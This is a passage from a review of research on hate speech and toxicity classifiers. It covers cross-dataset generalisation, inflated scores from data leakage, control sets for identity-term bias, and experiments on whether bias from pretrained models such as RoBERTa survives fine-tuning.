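| OLID | 62.7 | 73.1 | 91.6 | 77.4 |

Yin and Zubiaga summarise these results as drops of 2 to 30 points, but the full range is a little wider. The Davidson classifier lost 1.9 points when tested on Founta, and the Waseem and Hovy classifier lost 34.6 when tested on Davidson. The OLID classifier gained 14 points when tested on Founta, which suggests that the Founta tweets are easier to classify.

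For that reason, it is usually better to compare scores down a column than along a row. Every classifier in a column is tested on the same tweets, so the difficulty of the test doesn't affect the comparison. On the Founta test, the OLID classifier scored only 1.8 points lower than the classifier trained on Founta's own data. Swamy and colleagues attribute the small gap to similar content. They searched the Founta dataset for the terms the OLID team had used to collect tweets and got about 6,600 hits.

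It is less clear what makes a dataset good for training. Swamy and colleagues concluded that a larger share of abusive tweets helps, because a classifier trained on the Davidson dataset did well on other datasets. Yin and Zubiaga note that Wiegand and colleagues found almost the opposite. In the Wiegand study, the best training sets, Kaggle and Founta, had the smallest shares of abuse, and the team credited explicit abuse and broad sampling. Neither team could separate these explanations, because the studies used only four or six datasets, which differed in many ways at once.

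Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021), in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize...*, trained 1,698 classifiers of four types on nine English datasets. They then trained another model to predict each classifier's score from features of the datasets and the classifier. A classifier had to do well on its own dataset to do well on others. The categories in the training and test data mattered about as much as performance on the original dataset, and so did the share of words in the test data that were missing from the training data. Broad labels such as "toxic" or "offensive" worked better for training than "hate speech".

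The vocabulary result makes testing on a second dataset less useful for finding bias. Two teams that search with the same list of slurs will collect datasets with similar vocabularies and probably similar biases. Cross-dataset scores are therefore likely to be highest when the two datasets are most likely to share a bias.

### Scores that were too high to begin with

Some reported drops were large because the starting score was overstated. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two methods that had reached macro-F1 scores of 93 and 94 on Waseem and Hovy's dataset.

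In the first method, by Badjatiya and others, the model learned its word embeddings from all the labelled tweets, including the test tweets. When Arango and colleagues used only the training tweets for this step, the score fell from 93.1 to 73.1.

In the second, Agrawal and Awekar had made three copies of every hateful tweet to balance the classes, and only then split the data. If 15% of the tweets go into the test set, the chance that a tripled tweet has copies on both sides is

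1 − 0.85³ − 0.15³ ≈ 0.38

A program that only looks for exact repeats could identify 38% of the hateful tweets. Splitting the data before copying tweets lowered the score from 94.5 to 79.6.

Another problem was that two authors had written 65% of the hateful tweets in the version of the dataset that Arango and colleagues downloaded. When they put all of each author's tweets in either the training set or the test set, the two methods scored only 43.9 and 34.9. On a second dataset, from a 2019 competition on hate speech against immigrants and women, the scores were 47.5 and 47.2. So the classifiers did at least as badly on new authors in the old dataset as they did on a new dataset. Without the author split, differences between the datasets might have seemed to explain the poor result on the second one.

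Arango and colleagues then tried to repair the training data by allowing at most 250 tweets per author in each class and adding hateful tweets from the Davidson dataset. Macro-F1 on the competition data rose for both methods, which they describe as better generalisation. Their precision and recall figures also show how these changes affected the classification of harmless tweets.

| Method | Training data | Macro-F1 | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
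|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya | Original | 47.5 | 87.5% | 4.1% |
| Badjatiya | Repaired | 51.6 | 35.6% | 57.6% |
| Agrawal and Awekar | Original | 47.2 | 86.8% | 6.5% |
| Agrawal and Awekar | Repaired | 54.1 | 12.7% | 67.5% |

The repaired classifiers found far more hate speech, but they also flagged more than half of the harmless tweets. Many of those tweets presumably mention immigrants or women, since the competition was about those groups. Macro-F1 rose by 4 to 7 points even though the false positive rate rose more than tenfold, which is a good reason not to use macro-F1 as evidence about bias.

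### Combining datasets

Training on many datasets might average out the peculiarities of each one. Antypas and Camacho-Collados merged 13 datasets into a collection of 83,230 tweets and compared classifiers trained on all of it with those trained on a single dataset. Their best model had an average macro-F1 over 12 test sets of 70.7 when trained on the combined data and 61.0 when trained on the best single dataset.

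Much of that advantage came from size, since the combined training set had 58,213 tweets and the single one had 1,147. Training on 1,146 tweets drawn from across the collection, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, gave an average of 64.0. Variety and class balance together therefore accounted for about 3 of the 10 points.

Even two datasets about the same kind of hate can differ greatly. One classifier, trained on a dataset of sexist tweets, scored 87 on that dataset and 52 on Waseem's, where most of the hateful tweets are also sexist. Training on the combined data helped with some mistakes related to toxicity bias. A classifier trained only on HateX, which its makers collected using lists of hateful words, labelled a friendly birthday message sexist because it contained "b\*tch", while the classifier trained on the combined data labelled it harmless.

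The average of 70.7 isn't a true cross-dataset score, because the combined training data include tweets from the same dataset as each test set. Only one test set was new to every classifier. It had 151 harmless tweets and 20 hateful ones, collected with keywords for International Women's Day and the International Day Against Homophobia, Transphobia and Biphobia in 2022. On these tweets, all five types of model did better when trained on the small balanced sample than on the full collection. RoBERTa, for example, scored 78.3 with the small sample and 56.2 with the full collection. With so few hateful tweets and a single annotator, the difference might be noise, but this is the test in which harmless mentions of women and gay people should be most common.

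### Two recent tests

*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (Gajewska, 2026) tests whether a classifier for hateful language in general can recognise misogyny. The test used 867 Facebook comments about a controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a Polish influencer. Two large language models labelled the comments and an expert settled their disagreements. Gajewska fine-tuned two pretrained models, BERT and HerBERT, on BAN-PL, a collection of harmful posts from the website Wykop.pl. Gajewska also tested HerBERT-Guard and Bielik-Guard, which were already trained to detect several kinds of unsafe content, including hate, and did not train them further.

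The table shows macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 1. The last column is calculated from Gajewska's accuracy and F1 scores, assuming that the 174 test comments have the same share of neutral comments as the whole dataset.

| Classifier | BAN-PL test | Misogyny test | Neutral comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on BAN-PL | 0.875 | 0.568 | about 27% |
| HerBERT, trained on BAN-PL | 0.830 | 0.507 | about 66% |
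| HerBERT-Guard | 0.749 | 0.686 | about 10% |
| Bielik-Guard | 0.875 | 0.632 | about 11% |

The two general classifiers lost about 0.3 each, and Gajewska concludes that broad safety training transfers better. Both Guard models scored higher than BERT and HerBERT on the misogyny test, which supports this. The sizes of the drops are harder to compare because BERT and HerBERT had trained on BAN-PL, which gave them an advantage on that test, while the Guard models had trained on neither dataset. The models also learned from different amounts of data, with only 800 training posts for BERT and HerBERT.

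Part of the drop has nothing to do with transfer. Even when Gajewska trained BERT on the misogyny comments themselves, it scored 0.753, compared with 0.875 on BAN-PL. Training on a different dataset therefore accounts for about 0.19 of the 0.31 drop.

BERT and HerBERT also made different kinds of errors. Their scores were only 0.06 apart, but HerBERT flagged roughly two thirds of the neutral comments, while BERT missed more than half of the misogynistic ones. HerBERT would therefore have flagged ordinary comments about a famous woman much more often than BERT. The dataset has no comments about men, so it can't show whether the models would have classified those more accurately.

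Machine-written text is another kind of second dataset. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) labelled 7,838 passages that six language models had written about 34 identity groups, and ran eight hate speech detectors on them. Perspective API scored 0.878 on passages from GPT-3.5 but 0.621 on passages from GPT-4, mainly because it wrongly flagged 53.7% of GPT-4's harmless passages, compared with 18.5% of GPT-3.5's. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless passages and 17% of GPT-3.5's. Both models are now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about the text that language models write today.

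Shen and colleagues did break their results down by group, and the groups ranked differently depending on the test set. The table gives Perspective's F1 scores.

| Passages about | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 0.804 | 0.667 |
| Lesbian people | 0.836 | 0.675 |
| Bisexual people | 0.847 | 0.751 |
| Straight people | 0.757 | 0.834 |

Straight people had the lowest score of the four groups on human-written posts and the highest on machine-written passages. Both tests used Perspective, so the reversal must come from the text. A researcher who used only one of these datasets could have reported a bias in either direction, depending on which one they chose.

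They also replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the detector's output changed. The most influential word was "gay" in Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and an open detector called TweetHate. TweetHate had the best overall F1 of the eight, at 0.864, and it comes from the software library that distributes Antypas and Camacho-Collados's combined classifier. Wide training data and a high score evidently don't stop a detector from relying on identity terms. But a word's influence doesn't necessarily mean error, because a detector has to identify whom a sentence is about to recognise hate speech, and the passages were all about identity groups.

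### Why a lower score is not a measure of bias

At least four things besides bias change when a classifier meets a new dataset.

Swamy and colleagues found that their classifier trained on OLID labelled 57% of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data inoffensive. The classifier may have missed the sexism, or the OLID annotators may have defined offensiveness more narrowly. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) gives an example where a match in subject and definition mattered more than the size of the training set. A classifier trained on a very small set of anti-Asian posts, most of them explicit, recognised subtler anti-Asian abuse better than classifiers trained on the large Wikipedia and Founta datasets.

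A classifier's F1 score can change between datasets simply because the share of toxic comments differs. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones on every dataset. Its F1 on toxic comments would be 0.87 if 77% of the comments were toxic, as in Swamy and colleagues' version of the Davidson data. It would be 0.77 if 26% were toxic, as in their version of Waseem and Hovy's, and 0.43 if 5% were. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) removes this problem by resampling every dataset so that 30% of the posts are hateful.

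One of the 13 datasets that Antypas and Camacho-Collados used is about prejudice against East Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic. None of the best classifiers trained on a single dataset reached a macro-F1 of 20 on it. Its test set has 746 hateful tweets and 21 harmless ones, so flagging every tweet as hateful would have scored 49. The classifiers mostly failed to recognise a kind of hate they had seldom or never seen in training, which is a serious weakness but a different one from flagging harmless text.

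Slang and events change over time, and so do the datasets themselves. Teams often publish only tweet IDs, so anyone who wants the text has to download it again, and by then some tweets have disappeared. Waseem and Hovy labelled 1,972 tweets as racist, but Swamy and colleagues could recover only 17 of them. Their results on this dataset are therefore almost entirely a test of sexism detection, and they aren't comparable with results from people who downloaded the tweets earlier.

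A test in a second language changes all four at once and adds the difference between the languages.

### How a biased classifier keeps its score

The opposite failure is harder to notice because nothing in the grid looks wrong. In this invented example, two teams collect comments with the same list of slurs, and each builds a test set of 300 toxic and 700 harmless comments. A classifier trained on the first team's data gets the following results. The last two rows come from a control set of harmless sentences, each written once with an identity term and once with a neutral word such as "tall" in its place.

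| Test | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 240 of 300 | 60 of 700 | F1 = 0.80 |
| Second dataset | 240 of 300 | 60 of 700 | F1 = 0.80 |
| Control set with identity term | none present | 300 of 1,000 | FPR = 30% |
| Control set with neutral word | none present | 50 of 1,000 | FPR = 5% |

The classifier has the same F1 score on both datasets, 2 × 240 ÷ (2 × 240 + 60 + 60) = 0.80, so by the usual standard it generalises perfectly. But it flags 30% of harmless sentences that mention the group, compared with 5% of the same sentences without the mention.

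This barely affects F1 on the second dataset, which contains few harmless mentions of the term. Suppose there are 20 and the classifier wrongly flags 6. Correcting all six would raise F1 only to 0.81. The second dataset may also have many toxic comments that contain the term, and the bias helps the classifier catch them. If the same repair made it miss ten of these, F1 would fall to 0.79. A developer who chose the version with the higher F1 would then keep the biased one.

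Something close to this seems to have happened with real data. Swamy and colleagues' classifier lost only 1.9 points, the smallest loss in their table, when it moved from the Davidson dataset to the Founta test. Sap and colleagues found large dialect gaps in both datasets, and the teams that built them had both searched with terms from Hatebase. If annotators in both projects labelled friendly AAE tweets as abusive, a classifier that does the same is marked correct in either test. The good score doesn't prove that this happened, since the two datasets also have plenty of real abuse in common, but it gives no assurance that the classifier is fair.

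Even when the labels are right, overall accuracy can hide a large error on a small group of comments. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) tested a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments on the Founta tweets and examined the results by topic. In one explicitly offensive topic, the classifier caught every abusive tweet but also flagged 74% of the tweets that annotators had considered normal. The topic contained only 0.1% of all normal tweets, so these errors barely affected overall accuracy.

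### Control sets

A control set is a collection of sentences that researchers choose because they already know the right label for each one. In the simplest kind, every sentence is harmless, so every flag is an error. This kind can't replace an ordinary test, because a classifier that never flags anything would pass.

Template sentences, like the ones Dixon and colleagues used, are the easiest to make. Only the identity term changes between sentences, so any difference in scores must come from that term. But the sentences are shorter and plainer than most real comments, so they may cause errors that longer comments would not. Adding similar sentences to the training data can remove these errors without changing how the classifier treats real comments.

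News sentences that mention the groups are more natural and rarely toxic, and they use identity terms in many contexts. But journalists use standard English and mostly write *about* the groups, so these sentences can't show whether a classifier flags the way members of a group talk to each other. The contexts also differ between groups. If articles mention Muslims more often in connection with terrorism, a classifier could flag sentences about them more often because of words about violence rather than the word "Muslim".

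HateCheck goes further by including both hateful and harmless sentences and sorting them by what they test. The harmless ones include neutral and positive statements about groups, reclaimed slurs, and sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. A developer can see which kind of harmless sentence causes the errors, and whether a repair has made the classifier miss real hate. HateCheck's sentences are short and artificial too, and its uneven coverage of groups can create an apparent bias, as in Wang and Song's audit.

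None of these control sets is a good test for dialect. A good test needs harmless posts by people who speak the dialect, ideally paired with standard English versions that mean the same thing. Speakers also have to confirm both the meaning and the tone.

Using two or three different control sets is a sensible precaution. If a classifier flags "gay" in templates, news sentences and harmless comments, the bias is unlikely to be an artefact of one style of writing.

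### Tracing a bias to its source

A control set can show that two classifiers have the same bias, but to find the source of that bias, researchers need to replace each suspected source. If they suspect both a pretrained model and a set of labelled comments, they could choose an alternative to each, train a classifier with each of the four combinations, and measure the gap in false positive rate on the same control set.

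| Starting point | Original comments | Rebalanced comments |
|---|---|---|
| Biased pretrained model | 8 points | 6 points |
| Neutral pretrained model | 7 points | 1 point |
| No pretraining | 7 points | 1 point |

Replacing only the pretrained model lowers the gap by 1 point, and replacing only the comments lowers it by 2, but replacing both lowers it by 7. A study that replaced one at a time would miss this overlap between the two sources of bias. The 6-point gap in the top right cell shows that the pretrained model can pass on a bias when the labelled comments don't supply it.

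The bottom row is a check on the "neutral" model, since it is hard to be sure that a model pretrained on general text has no bias of its own. It also shows what bias the labelled comments can produce without pretraining. However, Steed and colleagues' classifier lost much of its accuracy without pretraining, and that drop can itself change the gap. One remedy is to adjust each classifier's cut-off score until they all flag the same share of ordinary harmless comments, say 5%, before comparing them on the control set. If their accuracy on toxic comments still differs widely, the comparison remains doubtful.

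Each cell needs several training runs. Training starts from partly random numbers and presents the comments in a random order, so two runs on identical data can end with different gaps. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two cells with n runs each has a standard error of

s × √(2 ÷ n)

With a standard deviation s of 2 points and five runs per cell, the standard error is about 1.3 points, too large to detect a transfer of 1 point. Reducing it to 0.5 points would take 32 runs per cell. A study that trains each classifier once can detect only large effects, so finding none doesn't rule out a small transfer.

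The same design works for two labelled datasets when the newer one borrowed something from the older. Researchers would build the newer dataset twice, once with the borrowed posts, labels or search terms and once with replacements, and train a classifier on each version. If the gap on the control set shrinks with the replacements, some of the bias came from the older dataset. If the gap stays the same, the newer dataset probably has another source of bias, and researchers would also have to vary the original comments to rule out an overlap.

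## Does bias from pretraining survive fine-tuning into a toxicity classifier?

Some bias from pretraining survives fine-tuning. When Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from their training data, a classifier built on a pretrained model still over-flagged mostly the same terms, while a classifier without pretraining did not. But the labelled comments can produce much of the same bias without pretraining, and attempts to remove bias from a model before fine-tuning have not reliably made the classifier fairer.

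### The bias transfer hypothesis

The bias transfer hypothesis has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, some of the bias from pretraining survives fine-tuning. In the strong form, the pretrained model mostly determines how biased the classifier is. (Steed and colleagues are inconsistent about the labels. Their introduction calls the "mostly determines" version the weaker one, but their statistical analysis treats it as the strong one.)

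If the strong form is true, developers should concentrate on the pretrained model, but if only the weak form is true, they also have to look at the labelled comments.

Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the smaller version of RoBERTa, which has 125 million parameters, by measuring bias for 50 identity terms. The terms that drew RoBERTa's most negative completions in the fill-in-the-blank test were often the ones that the fine-tuned classifier over-flagged, with a correlation of 0.59. "Gay" and "homosexual" were high on both lists. Either transfer or shared bias could produce this correlation, so the team then altered the pretrained model.

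### Altering the pretrained model

In some versions of RoBERTa, they added random noise to the embeddings, drawn from a uniform or Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In others, they skipped pretraining and started from random weights, averaging the results of ten runs. They then fine-tuned every version on the same Wikipedia comments and compared its biases, term by term, with those of the ordinary model.

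| Starting point | Accuracy | Intrinsic bias: correlation with ordinary model | Extrinsic bias: correlation with ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform noise | 93.1% | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.4% | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| No pretraining | 67.4% | −0.21 | 0.64 |

A correlation near 1 means that the same terms have the largest biases. Without pretraining, the model lacked the original pattern of intrinsic bias, as expected, but after fine-tuning it still over-flagged many of the same terms. It must have learned that pattern from the labelled comments, which is strong evidence that bias in a toxicity classifier does not come almost entirely from pretraining.

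The evidence against any transfer at all is weaker. A correlation of 0.64 accounts for only about 41% of the variation between terms, so the pattern did change. Median bias also fell a little when the team added noise or skipped pretraining, although the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and may have grown. In a second task, guessing people's occupations from their online biographies, the correlation without pretraining was 0.93, so pretraining seems to matter more for toxicity.

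The classifier's low accuracy without pretraining also makes that result hard to interpret. If about a tenth of the test comments were toxic, as in the Wikipedia data generally, a classifier with 67.4% accuracy must have flagged at least a quarter of the harmless ones. Some of the change in the pattern may come from these erratic errors.

### Deleting identity terms from the comments

The clearest evidence for transfer comes from scrubbing, which here means removing comments that mention an identity term from the data before fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues compared classifiers with and without scrubbing, and with and without pretraining, so their study has all four combinations needed to detect an overlap between bias from pretraining and bias from the fine-tuning data. The table shows how closely each classifier's pattern of bias matched the original.

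| | Comments with identity terms kept | Comments with identity terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the original) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Either source is enough to produce a similar pattern, and the resemblance disappears only when both are gone. (With 50 terms, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a modest resemblance could remain.)

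The right-hand column is a direct test of transfer, because both classifiers learned from the same scrubbed comments but only one was pretrained. The pretrained classifier kept a bias that the other lacked. It labelled even the word "gay" on its own as toxic.

Steed and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa learned from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult. The scrubbed comments may also have contributed to the bias. Some of the remaining toxic comments probably contained insults that RoBERTa had learned to associate with the deleted terms, so fine-tuning the model to classify those insults as toxic could have led it to classify "gay" as toxic too. In that case the bias would depend on both pretraining and the toxicity labels, even though no labelled comment used the word.

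Deleting only the toxic comments that mentioned a term had even less effect on the pretrained model, with a correlation of 0.99. This is surprising because the remaining uses of the term were all harmless and should have taught the classifier that it is acceptable. Without pretraining, the same deletion brought the correlation to −0.11. However, a few mentions of a word like "gay" were enough to give a model without pretraining the usual biases.

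These correlations describe which terms the classifier over-flags but not by how much, so the correlation would still be 1 if scrubbing had halved the bias for every term. In a separate analysis of the scrubbed, pretrained models, a 10% fall in mentions of a term went with a 7.2% fall in its false positive rate, so scrubbing may have reduced some biases without changing how the terms rank.

There is also a mistake in the paper's definition of bias. In words, Steed and colleagues describe the risk that a classifier flags a harmless comment, but their printed formula is

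FPBᵢ = P(not flagged | term i, toxic) ÷ P(not flagged | toxic)

This measures toxic comments that the classifier misses. The formula that matches their description is

FPBᵢ = P(flagged | term i, harmless) ÷ P(flagged | harmless)

It is probably a misprint, since the rest of the paper is about harmless comments and the results for "gay" fit that reading. But the team could not release the code that measured bias, so outsiders cannot easily confirm this.

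*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeated much of the experiment on a different model, BERT, using 25 identity terms and five runs for each version without pretraining. It also found that scrubbing reduced bias in the toxicity classifier only if the model had no pretraining. The study is not a very independent check, because it copies the original design closely, including the faulty formula. It also gives the toxicity results only as charts.

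In a new test on the occupation task, Baksi and colleagues found that balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies for each occupation did not help, but deleting 75 words with embeddings similar to those of the pronouns reduced the bias. Deleting only the obvious words can fail because other words carry the same information. They did not try deleting related words from the toxicity comments, which would have helped test why scrubbing failed there.

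### Which source matters more?

Steed and colleagues used regression to compare the two sources. In simplified form, they estimated

log FPBᵢ = β₁ × negative sentimentᵢ + β₂ × toxic shareᵢ + controls

Across all the pretrained versions, a rise of 0.1 (one standard deviation) in negative sentiment, the pretrained model's score for a term in the fill-in-the-blank test, was associated with 3.7% more false positives. A rise of 10 percentage points in toxic share, the proportion of labelled comments mentioning the term that are toxic, was associated with 6.3% more. The team concluded that the fine-tuning data matter more than the pretrained model.

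The detailed results make that conclusion look less secure. The 3.7% figure comes from pooling the ordinary model with the scrubbed and noisy versions, and just over half of the observations came from models with added noise. Noise scrambles the sentiment scores, which weakens their link with the classifier's errors.

| Models in the regression | Negative sentiment (β₁) | Toxic share (β₂) |
|---|---|---|
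| Ordinary RoBERTa | 0.591 | 0.650 |
| Scrubbed comments | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Added noise | 0.255 | 0.556 |
| All pretrained versions | 0.376 | 0.626 |
| No pretraining | 0.029 | 0.425 |

For ordinary RoBERTa, the coefficients for negative sentiment and toxic share are almost equal. A rise of 0.1 in negative sentiment goes with about 6% more false positives, and a 10-point rise in toxic share goes with a similar increase. This comparison depends on the units, because a standard deviation of toxic share could be much more or less than 10 points.

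The regression also gives little support to the team's preferred explanation for the original correlation of 0.59, which was that most of it arose because the same cultural associations appear in both the pretraining text and the comments. If toxic share captured that common cause, adding it to the regression should shrink the coefficient on negative sentiment. For ordinary RoBERTa, that coefficient barely changed, from 0.569 to 0.568. The coefficient on the team's second measure of intrinsic bias fell from 0.399 to 0.292 and was no longer statistically significant, which is closer to what they expected.

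This doesn't prove that the rest of the link is transfer, because toxic share ignores the other words in a comment, which a classifier can also learn from. The estimates are also less precise than they seem, because the 315 observations for ordinary RoBERTa are 45 terms, each counted seven times with different fill-in-the-blank sentences.

### Removing bias before or during fine-tuning

Adding noise damages everything a model has learned, so a more realistic test is to remove only the biased associations. The usual tool is SentDebias, which looks for directions in the embeddings that separate groups, such as men and women, and subtracts them:

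new h = h − γ Σⱼ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ

Here h is the embedding of a word or sentence, each vⱼ is one of the directions, and γ sets the strength of the correction, with a standard value of 1. Steed and colleagues tried values up to 50, but they reported results only for the occupation task, where the pattern of extrinsic bias barely changed (a correlation of 0.96). Neither their main text nor their appendix reports a SentDebias result for toxicity. Their claim that reducing intrinsic bias does little for toxicity classifiers is therefore based on their experiments with adding noise and skipping pretraining.

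In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023) applied SentDebias to toxicity classifiers. They used about 400,000 comments from Civil Comments and three pretrained models: BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact variant of BERT. They compared errors on comments about women versus men, Black or Asian people versus white people, and Jews or Muslims versus Christians.

They also tried correcting the fine-tuning data by adding copies of comments with the group names swapped, so that each group appeared in the same contexts and with the same share of toxic comments. For example, they copied a comment about Muslims to make versions about Jews and Christians. The table gives the FPR gap in percentage points.

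| Comparison | Model | Untreated | SentDebias before fine-tuning | Group names swapped in comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | ALBERT | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gender | BERT | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Gender | RoBERTa | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Race | ALBERT | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Race | BERT | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Race | RoBERTa | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Religion | ALBERT | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Religion | BERT | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
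| Religion | RoBERTa | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

(The paper prints BERT's untreated gender gap as 9.0 points here. That is almost certainly a slip for 0.9, because an earlier table gives 0.8 and the published correlations only fit a number of about that size.)

SentDebias narrowed the gap in two of the nine cases and widened it in six. Swapping names in the comments narrowed it in eight. Most of the gaps were small to begin with, and the tables don't show how much they vary between training runs, so a change of 0.1 points can't be distinguished from noise. The contrast between the two methods is still fairly clear overall.

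The classifiers differed more in the toxic comments they missed. The share of toxic comments that untreated RoBERTa caught differed by 16.0 points between Christians and the other two religious groups. SentDebias cut the difference to 10.0 points and name swapping cut it to 0.3. SentDebias improved all three of the team's fairness measures (the gaps in FPR, share of toxic comments caught and AUC) only for RoBERTa on religion.

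SentDebias's failure would be stronger evidence against transfer if the method had clearly removed the intrinsic bias. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis checked this with CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the share of pairs for which a model rates the more stereotyped sentence as more likely, so 0.5 is neutral. BERT's score for race went from 0.581 to 0.398, which is slightly further from neutral, on the other side. On the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which extends WEAT to whole sentences, every score stayed the same to three decimal places. An earlier study using the same code had found changes, so the measurement may have been faulty.

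The evidence for name swapping is also limited, because the team built their test set by swapping names in much the same way, so the repaired classifiers were tested on the kind of sentence they had been trained on. The results show that the classifiers treat a comment about Muslims and its copy about Christians alike, but not how they treat what people actually write about each group, which differs in more than the group's name.

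The repair did not reduce accuracy, and RoBERTa's AUC rose from 0.851 to 0.873. It worked less well to add reworded toxic comments until about half the comments for every group were toxic. All three models then flagged more harmless comments, and only two of the nine cases improved on every fairness measure.

Applying SentDebias after fine-tuning instead of before reduced AUC to between 0.42 and 0.56, about the same as guessing. FPR gaps were zero in most cases, but this was because most of these classifiers flagged almost everything or almost nothing, which treats all groups equally.

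Fine-tuning on corrected comments can therefore do more for fairness than this method of correcting the pretrained model. Steed and colleagues also cite work by Jin and others in which fine-tuning a model to reduce bias also lowered its bias in later tasks. These findings don't conflict with the scrubbing result. Scrubbing leaves a classifier with no examples of how people use a word harmlessly, while name swapping gives it many, which may be enough to override what it learned in pretraining.

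### Can intrinsic measures predict a classifier's bias?

If bias measured in a pretrained model (intrinsic bias) predicted bias in the fine-tuned classifier (extrinsic bias), a developer could compare pretrained models before paying to fine-tune them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable link between the two for older embeddings, including in hate speech detectors. Steed and colleagues did find a link for RoBERTa, with a correlation of 0.59 across identity terms.

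Elsafoury and Katsigiannis argue that earlier studies missed the link between bias from pretraining and bias in the classifier because their test sets were unbalanced. In the original Civil Comments test set, 27% of the comments about Black people were toxic, compared with 7% of those about Asian people. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis used name swapping to build a balanced set of 55,476 comments. The same RoBERTa classifier had a false positive rate gap for race of 1.4 points on the original set and 0.3 on the balanced one.

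On the balanced set, the paper reports a "consistent positive correlation" between CrowS-Pairs scores and unfairness, but its figures for BERT contradict this. The table shows the correlation between each intrinsic measure and the FPR gap. The SEAT column is calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs | SEAT |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| BERT | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| RoBERTa | 1.0 | −0.6 |

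CrowS-Pairs and SEAT give opposite results for every model. For RoBERTa, CrowS-Pairs correctly predicts that the largest gap is for religion, whereas SEAT predicts that it is for gender.

None of these correlations is reliable, because each is calculated from just three points: gender, race and religion. With so few points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis list 27 correlations between sources of bias and unfairness, and only one is significant, about as many as chance would produce. These correlations therefore give little support to their conclusion that biases in the fine-tuning data have a stronger influence than biases in the pretrained model. Their name-swapping experiment is much better evidence for it.

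Elsafoury seems to share some of these doubts. *Thesis Distillation* (2023), a summary of Elsafoury's thesis, describes the measured correlations between bias in language models and fairness on later tasks as mostly statistically insignificant. It recommends studying causes instead. The scrubbing experiment did this by comparing the classifiers' biases directly, without an intrinsic measure.

### Changing the pretraining text

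Another approach is to pretrain the same kind of model on different text. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*. They pretrained 12 BERT models in four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, with one of each size on English Wikipedia, one on text from across the web, and one on a mixture of the two. Three of the four researchers behind the RoBERTa study also worked on this one.

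The pretraining text clearly affected intrinsic bias. Web text expressed more negative sentiment than Wikipedia about almost every group, and models trained on it completed sentences about those groups more negatively, in one case producing "Muslim people are dangerous". Larger models generally had more of this bias, presumably because they learned the patterns in their training text more thoroughly.

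After fine-tuning, the trend reversed, and larger models had lower false positive rates and smaller differences between groups, whatever text they were pretrained on. A few terms, including "gay", "queer" and "homosexual", still had far higher rates than the rest at every model size and with every kind of pretraining text. The terms with the worst intrinsic scores were usually different, such as "elderly", "deaf" and "Muslim", so the fill-in-the-blank test poorly predicted which groups the classifiers would wrongly flag.

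Ali and colleagues think the high rates for "gay" and similar words came from the fine-tuning data, where these words probably appeared more often in toxic sentences. That would be a good explanation if they had fine-tuned on the Wikipedia comments, but they used the artificial sentences that Dixon and colleagues made by inserting identity terms into fixed phrases. If every term went into the same phrases, "gay" should have appeared in toxic sentences about as often as any other term.

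So the bias may well have come from pretraining. A model could learn to associate "gay" with hostility from either Wikipedia or the wider web, in which case replacing one with the other would not remove the association. The team did not train a version without pretraining, which would have tested this. They also stopped pretraining after 8,000 steps, which left their models weaker than the standard BERT, and even their largest model is tiny by current standards. Their results are therefore a poor basis for predicting how much bias survives in a much larger model.

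Pretraining text can affect the finished classifier. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues further pretrained existing language models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts, then fine-tuned them to detect hate speech. Models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate against groups such as Black and LGBTQ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting hate against groups such as white people and men.

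All the models were fine-tuned on the same labelled examples, so bias in those examples can't easily explain the difference between the models. This is good evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis. But the result concerns only which groups' abuse a classifier catches, and a model that catches more hate against a group might also flag more harmless comments about it.

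## Why does fine-tuning erase some biases and leave others?

Fine-tuning directly corrects a model only on the kinds of text that the new examples contain. A bias against an identity term can survive if no comment in the new dataset uses that term. If many harmless comments use it, they reduce the bias, and enough of them can remove it. This rule holds exactly for a model with a single layer of weights, but only roughly for deep networks, because training them on one word also changes how they respond to similar words.

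### The linear case

Salman and colleagues explain the rule with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of a comment by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total z into a probability p that the comment is toxic:

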